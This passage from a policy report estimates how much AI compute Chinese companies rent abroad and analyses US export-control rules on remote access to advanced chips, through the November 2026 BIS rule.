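| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

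ChinaTalk is least confident about the rented compute. It is most confident about the legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show roughly what they sold to China.

### A check based on demand

ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand, by calculating how many chips China's AI services would need. A second analyst made this estimate independently and compared it with the first analyst's only at the end. He estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He assumed that installed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, which implies about 431,000 of them. Adding 128,000 for training brought the total to roughly 558,000.

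The analyst then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any time. The others are in transit, waiting to be installed, held in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, the same total as the supply count.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the share of the fleet assumed to be at work. It would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, at 55% and again at 20%. Applying the 20% directly to the 237,000 busy inference chips and the training pool would give only about 1.8 million.

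The demand calculation tests the total compute, not the rented part, because it measures how much compute Chinese services need regardless of where the chips are. Rented chips probably also sit idle less often than owned ones, since the customer pays for every hour.

### Working down from every chip sold

King instead looked for upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, King started with Epoch AI's data on all the advanced AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon have supplied since 2022, then subtracted those that a Chinese company could not be renting.

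| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold or deployed from 2022 to the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services | about 16 million |
| Remove compute that cloud providers set aside for leading US AI developers | about 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's remaining customers, which Epoch groups as "Other" | about 9 million |

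The 9 million figure is an upper limit, because Chinese companies would reach it only by renting every available chip in the world outside the leading American laboratories, leaving none for banks, universities or other startups. The figure is also more than three times ChinaTalk's April estimate for all of China's compute.

The true ceiling is probably lower, because King's calculation doesn't appear to exclude all the chips that cloud companies keep for their own products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google's TPU chips alone amount to almost 4 million H100e, and notes that the big cloud companies rent out only part of what they own.

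King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the real number is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. It could be lower, because some reports describe capacity that Chinese companies only plan to rent, and those plans can fall through, as Tencent's lease of 100,000 chips from Oracle did in November.

King's range is much wider than ChinaTalk's because King does not guess how much undiscovered rental exists. ChinaTalk's number is more useful, but it depends on a multiplier that assumes how much rental is undiscovered.

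### Counting capacity in Johor and Batam

Data centers are hard to hide, so another approach is to count capacity at the sites where Chinese companies probably rent. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites in Johor and Batam with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026.

This number is more reliable than a multiplier because it is based on particular buildings, but it is still uncertain who uses the chips inside them. If a site with several tenants is counted as Chinese, the figure will be too high.

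The count also leaves out smaller and more distant clusters. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway.

The growth in Johor and Batam is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. If Chinese companies already rented 1.03 million H100e in April, and these sites kept adding about 70,000 a month, the total should have reached about 1.5 million by November. ChinaTalk's November estimate was 1.2 million. The April simulation may have already counted some of the later growth by including clusters that were still under construction, or the November estimate may be too low. Both totals fall well within April's range, so the difference is not alarming, but "about one million" could easily be off by half a million.

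### The estimates from late 2026

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies had about 1 million H100e of rented compute, out of a total of 4.6 million. It forecast 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, says the totals cover Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, but does not break down the rented compute by company or site. The 2027 forecast is more speculative because it depends on data centers that operators had yet to fill.

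The Institute for Progress also expected American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027. That would be about 5.7 million H100e, roughly half of it from the 2.8 million H100e of rented compute. This supports 80,000 Hours' description of renting as the biggest channel through which Chinese companies get American chips, but the two sources are probably not independent. 80,000 Hours cites the Institute for Progress elsewhere in the piece, and several of their figures are the same.

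ChinaTalk built a new model in November and found that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third in its April estimate. It also estimated how much compute could help train the most advanced models, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips because such training requires large clusters. Rented chips made up a third of that smaller total, or about 1.2 million H100e. ChinaTalk compares this to what the US developer Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

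If the 1.2 million H100e of rented compute is a third of China's frontier compute, then China has about 3.6 million H100e of frontier compute. If roughly the same 1.2 million is also a fifth of all Chinese compute, the overall total is about 6 million. The other 2.4 million would be in smaller clusters or otherwise unsuitable for frontier training. Rented chips make up a larger share of frontier compute than of all compute because they are in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips.

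This case relies on a weak definition of frontier compute. INF Tech's 2,304 chips just pass a threshold of 2,000, although Tan considers such a cluster far too small to train a new advanced model. A higher threshold would exclude clusters both inside and outside China. It would probably raise the rented share because the Johor sites are so large, but ChinaTalk calls its own numbers illustrative.

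The November model also counts rented compute as a major part of what Chinese laboratories can train on, so it no longer reflects ChinaTalk's April doubts about latency.

### Why the shares differ so much

The quantities of rented compute are fairly similar, but the shares range from about 20% to 37%. The table shows where the differences come from, with quantities in millions of H100e.

| Estimate | Rented compute | China's total | Rented share |
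|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 (0.6–1.8) | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) | 37% |
| King, May 2026 | 0.67 to 9 | Not given | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 22% |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, all compute | about 1.2 | about 6 (implied) | about 20% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, frontier compute only | about 1.2 | about 3.6 (implied) | about 33% |

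Most of the drop from 37% to 22% comes from growth in the total. Chinese chipmakers have been increasing production quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects to make 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu about 1 million between them, and Cambricon 300,000. At the conversion rates ChinaTalk used in April, those chips would add about 1.45 million H100e, raising the April total from 2.8 million to about 4.25 million, most of the way to the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million. This check is rough because some chips are newer models with different specifications and not all will be in use by the end of the year.

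The estimates also differ in whether "China's compute" includes rented chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, which seems to include only chips that Chinese organizations own. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e of rented compute would raise the total to about 3 million, of which 34% would be rented.

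King's article compares rented compute with what China owns. It says that ChinaTalk's one million rented H100e would raise China's compute by at least 80%, which implies that China owns no more than about 1.25 million H100e. ChinaTalk's own count is 1.8 million. An 80% increase would make rented compute 44% of the total, compared with the 37% share given above. The shares differ because the two sources disagree about how many chips China owns.

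The agreement on about one million is not strong evidence either, because the analysts use many of the same news reports and much of the same Epoch AI data. King cites ChinaTalk's estimate as support, and two of the estimates come from ChinaTalk. If reporters have overlooked a large group of renters, such as small companies using neoclouds in Europe, all the estimates could be too low.

### Chinese official figures

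Chinese statistics offer another way to estimate the total, though in a different unit, the exaflop, which is a billion billion calculations a second. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report on an industry conference in Hunan, states that China had 2,592 exaflops of AI compute at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, and 52 AI computing centers with more than 10,000 chips each. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast a nearly identical 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, rising to 10,524 by 2030.

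The Chinese figure of 2,592 exaflops is hard to convert into H100e because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit ones. The Chinese figure therefore equals about 1.3 million H100e if it refers to 8-bit calculations, and 2.6 million if it refers to 16-bit ones. More precise formats make an even bigger difference. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that a Chinese total of 1,882 exaflops would shrink to between 120 and 230 under the standard for ranking scientific supercomputers.

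The 16-bit reading seems more likely. A reader of ChinaTalk's April article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. In 16-bit terms that is about 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, while in 8-bit terms it would be only 800,000.

If the official figures cover only machines in China, as seems likely, they leave out compute rented abroad. Adding 1.2 million rented H100e to the 16-bit figure for September 2026 gives a total of 3.8 million and a rented share of about 31%, well above ChinaTalk's figure of one fifth. But the official total may also leave out smuggled chips, which their owners have good reason not to report, so 31% is probably too high.

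### What H100-equivalents leave out

Even an exact count in H100e would not fully measure how useful rented chips are to Chinese developers, because the unit reflects only peak arithmetic speed.

Huawei's Ascend 910C shows how much a chip's peak speed can differ from its usefulness for training. ChinaTalk's April count treats 650,000 of these chips as about 499,000 H100e, or 0.77 each. An H20 counts as only 0.15, so the 910C is about five times as fast at peak. Yet ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* says the 910C is slightly worse than the H20 for training.

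If each 910C counted the same as an H20, China's total in April would have been about 2.4 million H100e instead of 2.8 million, and the rented share would have been 42%. That adjustment probably discounts the 910C too much, since the H20 outperforms its rating for some uses. But it suggests that comparisons in H100e understate how important rented chips are for training, because most rented chips are fast Nvidia models, while much of the compute inside China comes from other chips.

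For inference (running finished models), the bias may go the other way. ChinaTalk thinks it is arguable that an H20 is as good as an H100 for inference. If so, the nearly 1.5 million H20s in China provide more inference capacity than all the rented compute. Losing its rented chips would then hurt a company's training much more than its ability to serve users in China, though this reasoning doesn't extend to users overseas.

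Using more chips can make up for these differences in quality to some extent, as Huawei's CloudMatrix systems show, but it helps less when the weaker chips are also scarce. Jensen Huang argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2026 that the differences matter little, because AI is a parallel computing problem and China could use its cheap energy to connect four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk replied that China also makes far fewer AI chips than the United States, and that its companies compete with each other for them. A developer that tried to follow Huang's advice would need to gather a very large share of the country's chips in one place.

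The unit also counts chips without accounting for how long anyone uses them, which is a particular problem for renting. A developer that leases 10,000 H100s for three months gets the same amount of computation as one that owns 2,500 for a year, if both keep them equally busy. A count taken during the lease would record 10,000 H100e, and one taken after it ended would record none. This matters little for leases of several years, which seem to make up most of the known market, but short rentals from neoclouds are much harder to represent.

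### How fast rental was growing before the rule

About three weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule, the Institute for Progress published a forecast that China's rented compute would reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. The forecast therefore gives some idea of what might have happened without the restriction. Rented compute would have nearly tripled in a year, providing 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that China was expected to gain.

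That would have required adding 1.8 million H100e in a year, or 150,000 a month, about twice the recent pace in Johor and Batam. If those sites had kept adding 70,000 a month after October 2026, and ChinaTalk's figure of 1.2 million is right, Chinese companies would have been renting about 2.2 million H100e by the end of 2027.

Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis had predicted even slower growth, according to ChinaTalk. It expected overseas leasing by the large Chinese cloud companies to double by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts of electrical capacity. By comparison, ChinaTalk expects US data centers to have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The two growth forecasts are closer than they look, because SemiAnalysis was counting electricity, and newer chips do more calculations with the same amount of it. Its forecast also seems to cover only the largest companies, so it would not include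 Moonshot or INF Tech. Even so, doubling over about three years is much slower than tripling in one.

Demand would probably have supported the faster forecast. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies wanted far more than 5 million AI chips in 2026, while the domestic industry could supply at most 3.5 million, about 1 million of which came from factories overseas. Demand could more than double in 2027. Buyers ordered more than 6 million of a new Nvidia workstation card that complies with US export rules, at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied unsuccessfully to buy 1.12 million H200s for Southeast Asia, which suggests that they wanted to expand there much faster than they had been able to.

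The more immediate obstacle came from Nvidia, which by November 2026 had told its cloud partners worldwide that at least 51% of their services had to go to customers from outside China. The instruction was verbal and applied only to new leases. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it.

Under a quota like this, how much an operator can rent to Chinese companies depends on how many other customers it can find. If the quota applied to compute and covered every new lease, renting another 1.8 million H100e to Chinese companies would have required renting almost 1.9 million to other customers. One Singapore company told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Datasection, by contrast, claimed that it could replace a departing Chinese tenant within a week or so, but it was talking about a few thousand chips, not the whole region.

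Because of Nvidia's quota, the Institute for Progress's forecast may have been too high even without the BIS rule. It is unclear whether its analysts knew about the quota. If neither BIS nor Nvidia had tightened its restrictions further, 2 to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027 seems a reasonable guess. With the quota in place, the number could have been considerably lower.

### What data would narrow the range

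Customer records from cloud providers would improve estimates the most, because they would show how many chips each Chinese company rents, where, and for how long. A measured figure could then replace the multiplier in ChinaTalk's April simulation. ChinaTalk has called for the US government to require such records and to make Nvidia tell officials who uses its chips at foreign neoclouds in Southeast Asia.

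The first official figures may come from the BIS rule. Existing providers have until February 2027 to obtain licenses, and their applications should give BIS a much better idea of the size of the clusters that serve Chinese companies. BIS expects about a hundred additional applications a year under the rule. License applications are normally confidential, so the public may not see them, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data in November 2026 and could do so again. Providers that stop serving Chinese customers, or ignore the rule, would not appear in the applications.

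Trade data could provide a better upper limit than King's 9 million, because a country's data centers cannot contain more imported chips than the country has imported, minus those it has re-exported. Epoch AI's database of AI chip imports, described in its *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs and production data from around the world to estimate where chips are. For Malaysia, such an estimate would show how many chips are available to rent in total, but not who rents them. Smuggling would make it less accurate, because chips that leave the country illegally still appear in its imports.

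Any of these sources could miss rentals made through intermediaries. For example, the Chinese developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia would have appeared in the data center's records as a Malaysian customer.

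## Why could Chinese companies legally rent chips they could not buy?

US export controls apply to transfers of goods, software and technology. When a customer logs in to a rented server in Johor, the chips stay there and the customer receives only the results of a calculation. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in which BIS sets out who needs a license and for what, may require a license to send an item out of the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or to change its user or use within the same foreign country (an in-country transfer). The EAR also cover some foreign products made with American technology, including Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan.

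A typical rental before 19 November 2026 seemed to need no license at any stage. A server maker shipped the chips to a Malaysian operator, and the controls did not cover shipments to Malaysia if the buyer had no Chinese parent company. The operator sold computing time to a Chinese developer, which BIS had long described as a service outside the EAR. The developer then copied its trained model to China, and BIS was not enforcing any control on AI models. However, BIS now holds that some of the largest rentals needed a license all along.

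### The advice of 2009

The distinction between an item and a service goes back to a letter of 13 January 2009, in which BIS explained how the EAR applied to companies that let customers store data or run programs on remote computers. The agency said that providing computational capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009).

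A provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because the regulations didn't cover the service. If a customer sent its results abroad, BIS would not treat the provider as the exporter, because the customer received the main benefit.

The letter also set limits. Non-public software and manuals remained under the EAR if the provider sent them to the customer. Americans still needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

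A license exception known as APP let companies export some computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS wrote in a less famous passage that this condition still applied if a provider imported the computer and used it to offer a service outside the EAR. It exempted clouds that spread work over many machines, where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.

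The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same reasoning to software in November 2014. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned programs that customers use on a remote server without downloading them. BIS found that this use was not an export of software, even when the user was a foreign government. DeButts (2014) counted this as the agency's third opinion on cloud services and thought the three together fully explained how providers could serve foreign users without a license.

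Neither letter addressed a foreign operator that imports thousands of restricted chips for a single Chinese customer. The 2014 opinion was about servers in the United States. An advisory opinion is a reply to one inquirer about one set of facts, and BIS ended the 2009 letter by warning that different facts might lead to different obligations. Companies came to rely on the 2009 letter anyway, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general.

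### "For an entity" headquartered in China

BIS's October 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries. From 17 November 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR required exporters to get a license to send such chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" that was headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. The same applied to Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo.

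The rule clearly covered a ByteDance subsidiary ordering servers in Singapore. It was much less clear whether it covered a Malaysian operator that orders 2,000 H100s and rents all of them to a company in Shanghai. The chips are arguably for the operator, which buys and owns them and uses them to run a business, but they are also arguably for the Shanghai company, since nobody else will use them and the operator would not have ordered them otherwise. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review point out that BIS did not expressly include computing delivered as a service.

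The broader reading also needs a cutoff for how much Chinese use counts. A cloud company with a hundred customers, three of them Chinese, does not buy its chips "for" those three in any ordinary sense. The case is less clear if two Chinese companies together use 60% of a cluster. BIS gave no percentage in its 2023 rule, although it knew about the problem, since the same document asked the public how it should deal with IaaS.

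Most of the industry adopted the narrower reading. Operators bought chips and rented them to Chinese developers, and some of these deals were large enough to appear in stock exchange filings.

### Checking customers instead of banning them

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity, so it could apply whether or not a rental counted as an export.

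The proposal would have missed most of the known leases in Asia, even if every provider had complied. Datasection is Japanese and Indosat is Indonesian, so neither would have had to check its customers unless it was reselling an American company's service. The proposal would have applied more naturally to Oracle, which is American. The department had not finalized it when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. In May 2026, King observed that no cloud provider was known to share its Chinese rental figures with the government, which suggests that nothing equivalent had replaced the proposal.

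### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last major chip rule would have gone much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for destinations and buyers that BIS considered safe. The rule affected renting in two ways.

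A company outside the favored countries could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year without a license, according to the National Law Review. That is about 1,700 H100s. An operator in Malaysia that wanted 36,000 Blackwell chips would have needed BIS's approval, and BIS could have asked who would use them.

The rule also created a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Even if a data center sends its Chinese customer no chips, someone has to send the weights to China for the customer to run the model there, and an export rule can cover that file. The control applied only to certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. It would not have stopped a Chinese laboratory from training a model abroad and then publishing the weights for anyone to download.

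BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce any of this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and US allies. BIS said it would write a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. Tencent, ByteDance and INF Tech made most of their known deals for Blackwell chips during that period.

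The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule moved the license requirement for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6, where it became part of a new worldwide system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, exporters became unsure whether the older requirement for Chinese-owned buyers still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

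BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, confirming that it had been enforcing the 2023 requirement throughout. Just before that, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that BIS adopted its non-enforcement policy without first sending the required notices to Congress and the GAO's head. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), that finding did not affect license requirements older than the AI Diffusion Rule.

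### The warning of May 2025

BIS still addressed some renting when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement on 13 May 2025 about chips used to train AI models, it warned that training models for companies headquartered in China could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The warning applied to exporters, which needed a license to ship chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve one of those purposes. It also applied to operators that already had the chips, which needed a license before using them for such training. Americans who helped with the training could also need a license. The policy extended the weapons exception in the 2009 letter, under which a service outside the EAR could still require a license if the provider knew the service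 would assist certain weapons programs.

Training a model for a Chinese company was therefore a warning sign that called for more questions, but not a violation by itself. A Malaysian operator whose Chinese tenant was building a shopping assistant could ask about military uses, record the answer and continue. BIS also told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review.

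The test depended on knowledge, which export law defines more broadly than ordinary speech does. It includes awareness that something is highly likely, so an exporter can't avoid the test by declining to ask obvious questions. Even so, an exporter can know that a tenant is Chinese without knowing that its language model will end up in a military intelligence agency. The end use of a general-purpose model is especially hard to know, because the same model can write advertisements and analyze intercepted messages. The developer itself may not know at the time of training who all the users will be.

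More than a year later, in June 2026, Baker McKenzie was still advising data centers to consult the policy whenever they took on new customers, added capacity or changed their services.

### Conditions on the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with remote access more directly when it opened the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. Its rule on license reviews requires the recipient of the chips to check who its customers are, using know-your-customer procedures, to prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS presumably wanted to keep a Chinese cloud company with approved chips from renting them to users that could not have obtained a license themselves.

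This condition had a precedent in the old APP exception. In both cases BIS allowed the export of hardware but restricted who could use it over a network, so it didn't have to decide whether computing time was an export. This works only when the exporter relies on a license or a license exception. An operator in Malaysia usually needed neither, so BIS had nothing to attach a condition to. As a result, an H200 in Shenzhen could come with stricter rules on remote users than a more powerful B200 in Johor, Malaysia.

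### BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule

The November 2026 rule mainly restricts future shipments and the continuation of existing rentals. But BIS also used it to state, as quoted by WilmerHale, that section 744.23 already required a license when a Chinese company was a data center's only remote user or its "primary" one, meaning that it used more than half of the "total compute". BIS adds that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

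The National Law Review describes the result as a retroactive ban on providing infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to China, in force but unnoticed since 2023. That description is somewhat too broad. Under the wording WilmerHale quotes, a data center that rented 30% of its computing power to Tencent would not have broken the older rule, although it may well need a license under the new one. The dispute is about dedicated clusters and data centers with one dominant Chinese tenant, which include several of the biggest deals.

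BIS's best argument relies on the word "for". If the agency had wanted to cover only chips delivered to Chinese companies, it could have written "to". An operator that orders servers because a Chinese customer has promised to rent all of them is, in a fairly natural sense, buying them for that customer. The license requirement applies to the shipment of the chips from the server maker to the operator, which is plainly an export or reexport of goods. BIS can therefore accept that renting out computing time is a service and still say that the earlier shipment needed a license.

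The 2009 letter supports this argument more than its reputation suggests. In it, BIS said that restrictions on remote users could still apply to a computer in a cloud provider's data center. BIS waived them only where nobody could identify the machine a customer was using. That reasonably described a shared cloud in 2009, but Indosat knew which 32 racks it had installed for INF Tech.

The case against the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mostly about what it told people. In May 2026, BIS wrote guidance specifically to clarify the 2023 requirement, which was an obvious opportunity to mention renting. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) does not mention remote access or a 50% threshold, although newspapers had been reporting on Chinese companies' rented clusters in Southeast Asia for months. It also refers to exports "to" entities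 headquartered in China in one paragraph and items "for" them in another, as if the two words meant the same thing.

The policy statement of May 2025 also suggests that chip shipments for a Chinese tenant using more than half of a data center did not always need a license. If they had, an exporter would have had no reason to investigate the military uses of that tenant's models before deciding whether to apply. The statement does not strictly contradict such a requirement, since its test also covers tenants that use less than half of a data center. But a company reading it at the time would have been unlikely to guess that the largest rentals were already illegal without a license.

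BIS's description of its own rule is ambiguous too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the restriction on data centers both a new control and "a logical extension of existing controls". An extension normally covers something the original did not. BIS could reply that the new part is the lower threshold, which catches tenants with a small share of a large data center. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to preventing companies from circumventing existing restrictions, which fits either view.

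Most law firms that have written about the rule treat renting chips as previously permitted. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) is the most definite, concluding from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that earlier controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule breaks new ground, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to a "remote access gap" in the earlier controls.

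Some law firms are more careful. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access, and WilmerHale calls the question "less settled" than that of direct sales. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past data centers as significant but contestable. These firms advise chip sellers and data centers, so they have some reason to prefer a reading that clears their clients. But WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

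BIS's reading of "for an entity" seems defensible, at least where one Chinese company uses a whole cluster. It is a much weaker basis for punishing companies that acted before November 2026. American courts generally expect an agency to give fair warning of what a rule prohibits, but BIS published its 50% figure three years after the rule took effect.

### What the dispute could mean for past deals

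The effect on a given deal would depend first on how BIS measures "total compute". INF Tech's 2,304 chips are probably 100% of the cluster that Indosat bought for it, but they would be a smaller share of a larger data center with other tenants. Similarly, if Tencent could use all 15,000 chips in Osaka and Sydney, it would have about three-quarters of the 20,180 chips that Datasection was running in May 2026. Tencent may be able to use only some of the 15,000, so its share of Datasection's chips could be above or below half. Its share of the chips at the Osaka site alone may well be higher than its share of the company's total.

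Aolani's statement that ByteDance would be only one of many customers may not be enough to show that its planned Malaysian cluster would comply with US export controls. Under BIS's reading, it would matter whether ByteDance would use more than half of the computing power.

BIS would also have to show what the seller knew when it shipped the chips. This seems easiest in the INF Tech deal, because Indosat reportedly ordered the servers only after Aivres had found it a Chinese tenant. Datasection announced its purchase for Osaka a few days before it announced its customer, although the two companies were probably discussing the order earlier. A seller would have a much better defense if it shipped chips to a general cloud company that signed a Chinese tenant six months later. BIS might then argue that the operator made an in-country transfer by giving the chips a new user, but this again depends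 on whether a remote customer receives a chip at all.

Datasection also says the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips, which could give it another defense. The strength of that defense depends on what Datasection told the department about Tencent and what form the approval took, and neither is public.

BIS could also face trouble over which section of the EAR contains the rule. WilmerHale reports that BIS bases its claim on section 744.23. But in its May 2026 guidance, BIS says the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to section 742.6 in January 2025, before the shipments for Osaka, Sydney and Jakarta. A defense lawyer would probably raise this, though it may make little practical difference because both sections cover chips "for" entities headquartered in China.

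An unlicensed shipment can put the operator in violation as well as the seller. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars companies from using, storing or servicing an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. However, BIS's May 2026 guidance allows "bona fide" data center operators to keep using and maintaining their chips until further notice. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) reads this as covering data centers that received chips without a valid license.

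But the exemption may not help an operator with a large Chinese tenant. It applies only to operators whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR, and BIS now disputes that majority rentals are. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS has not defined "bona fide" operator. BIS also wrote the exemption to address the consequences of that guidance, before it had published its views on remote users.

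Sellers and operators therefore face an awkward decision about whether to report past deals. Civil penalties under US export law can reach twice the value of a transaction, or about $200 million for a $100 million purchase like Indosat's, and voluntary disclosure usually reduces them. But a company that reports a rental as a violation largely accepts BIS's interpretation of a rule that most lawyers had read differently. If it stays silent, it can still dispute that interpretation, but it risks a larger penalty if BIS learns about the tenant from someone else.

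## What does the November 2026 remote access rule require?

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know that Chinese companies get, or will get, more than 12 million TPP of computing power there, equivalent to about 760 H100s. This limit makes the argument over "for an entity" less important for new rentals. Data centers already over the limit have until about 17 February 2027 to get a license. A separate requirement covers shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, whatever the use, unless the buyer is American.

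### How the rule came about

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had earlier shelved similar draft rules of its own, including one that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling fears.

Washington's interest revived in July 2026, when Moonshot brought out Kimi K3. Its benchmark scores came close to those of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Within weeks, Kratsios made his accusation against Moonshot and BIS began its review of Chinese rentals of compute abroad. Stanciuc called such rentals completely legal in August, but BIS argued in November that some of them never had been.

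A scandal at Nvidia added pressure. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the week before the rule came out, after admitting a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US criminal investigation. According to ChinaTalk, the scandal drew attention to the Commerce Department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, whom critics accused of stalling a crackdown on chip smuggling. The rule is 132 pages long, according to the National Law Review, so officials had probably written most of it before Huang resigned, and the scandal explains its timing better than its content.

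BIS has to process licenses under the rule, but it released the rule with an unusual disclaimer, describing it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale interprets the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

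### Which chips, data centers and customers count

The main control is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It covers advanced chips, including the Hopper and Blackwell generations, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.)

The EAR's "de minimis" provisions normally exempt a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of American parts. According to Holland & Knight, companies cannot rely on those provisions for a foreign-made server containing the chips if they have reason to know, at any point in the chain, that the server will end up in a restricted use.

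The rule can apply to a data center anywhere outside the United States, whether in Johor, Osaka or Sydney, and it makes no exception for those that American companies run abroad, according to WilmerHale. Oracle's sites in Malaysia therefore fall under the same control as Indosat's in Jakarta.

The rule covers customers that are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country in Group D:5. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in that group, including Russia and Iran, though the rule is aimed mainly at China. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for export control purposes. A Japanese company that employs a Chinese engineer is not treated as Chinese, because the test depends on the company rather than the individual user.

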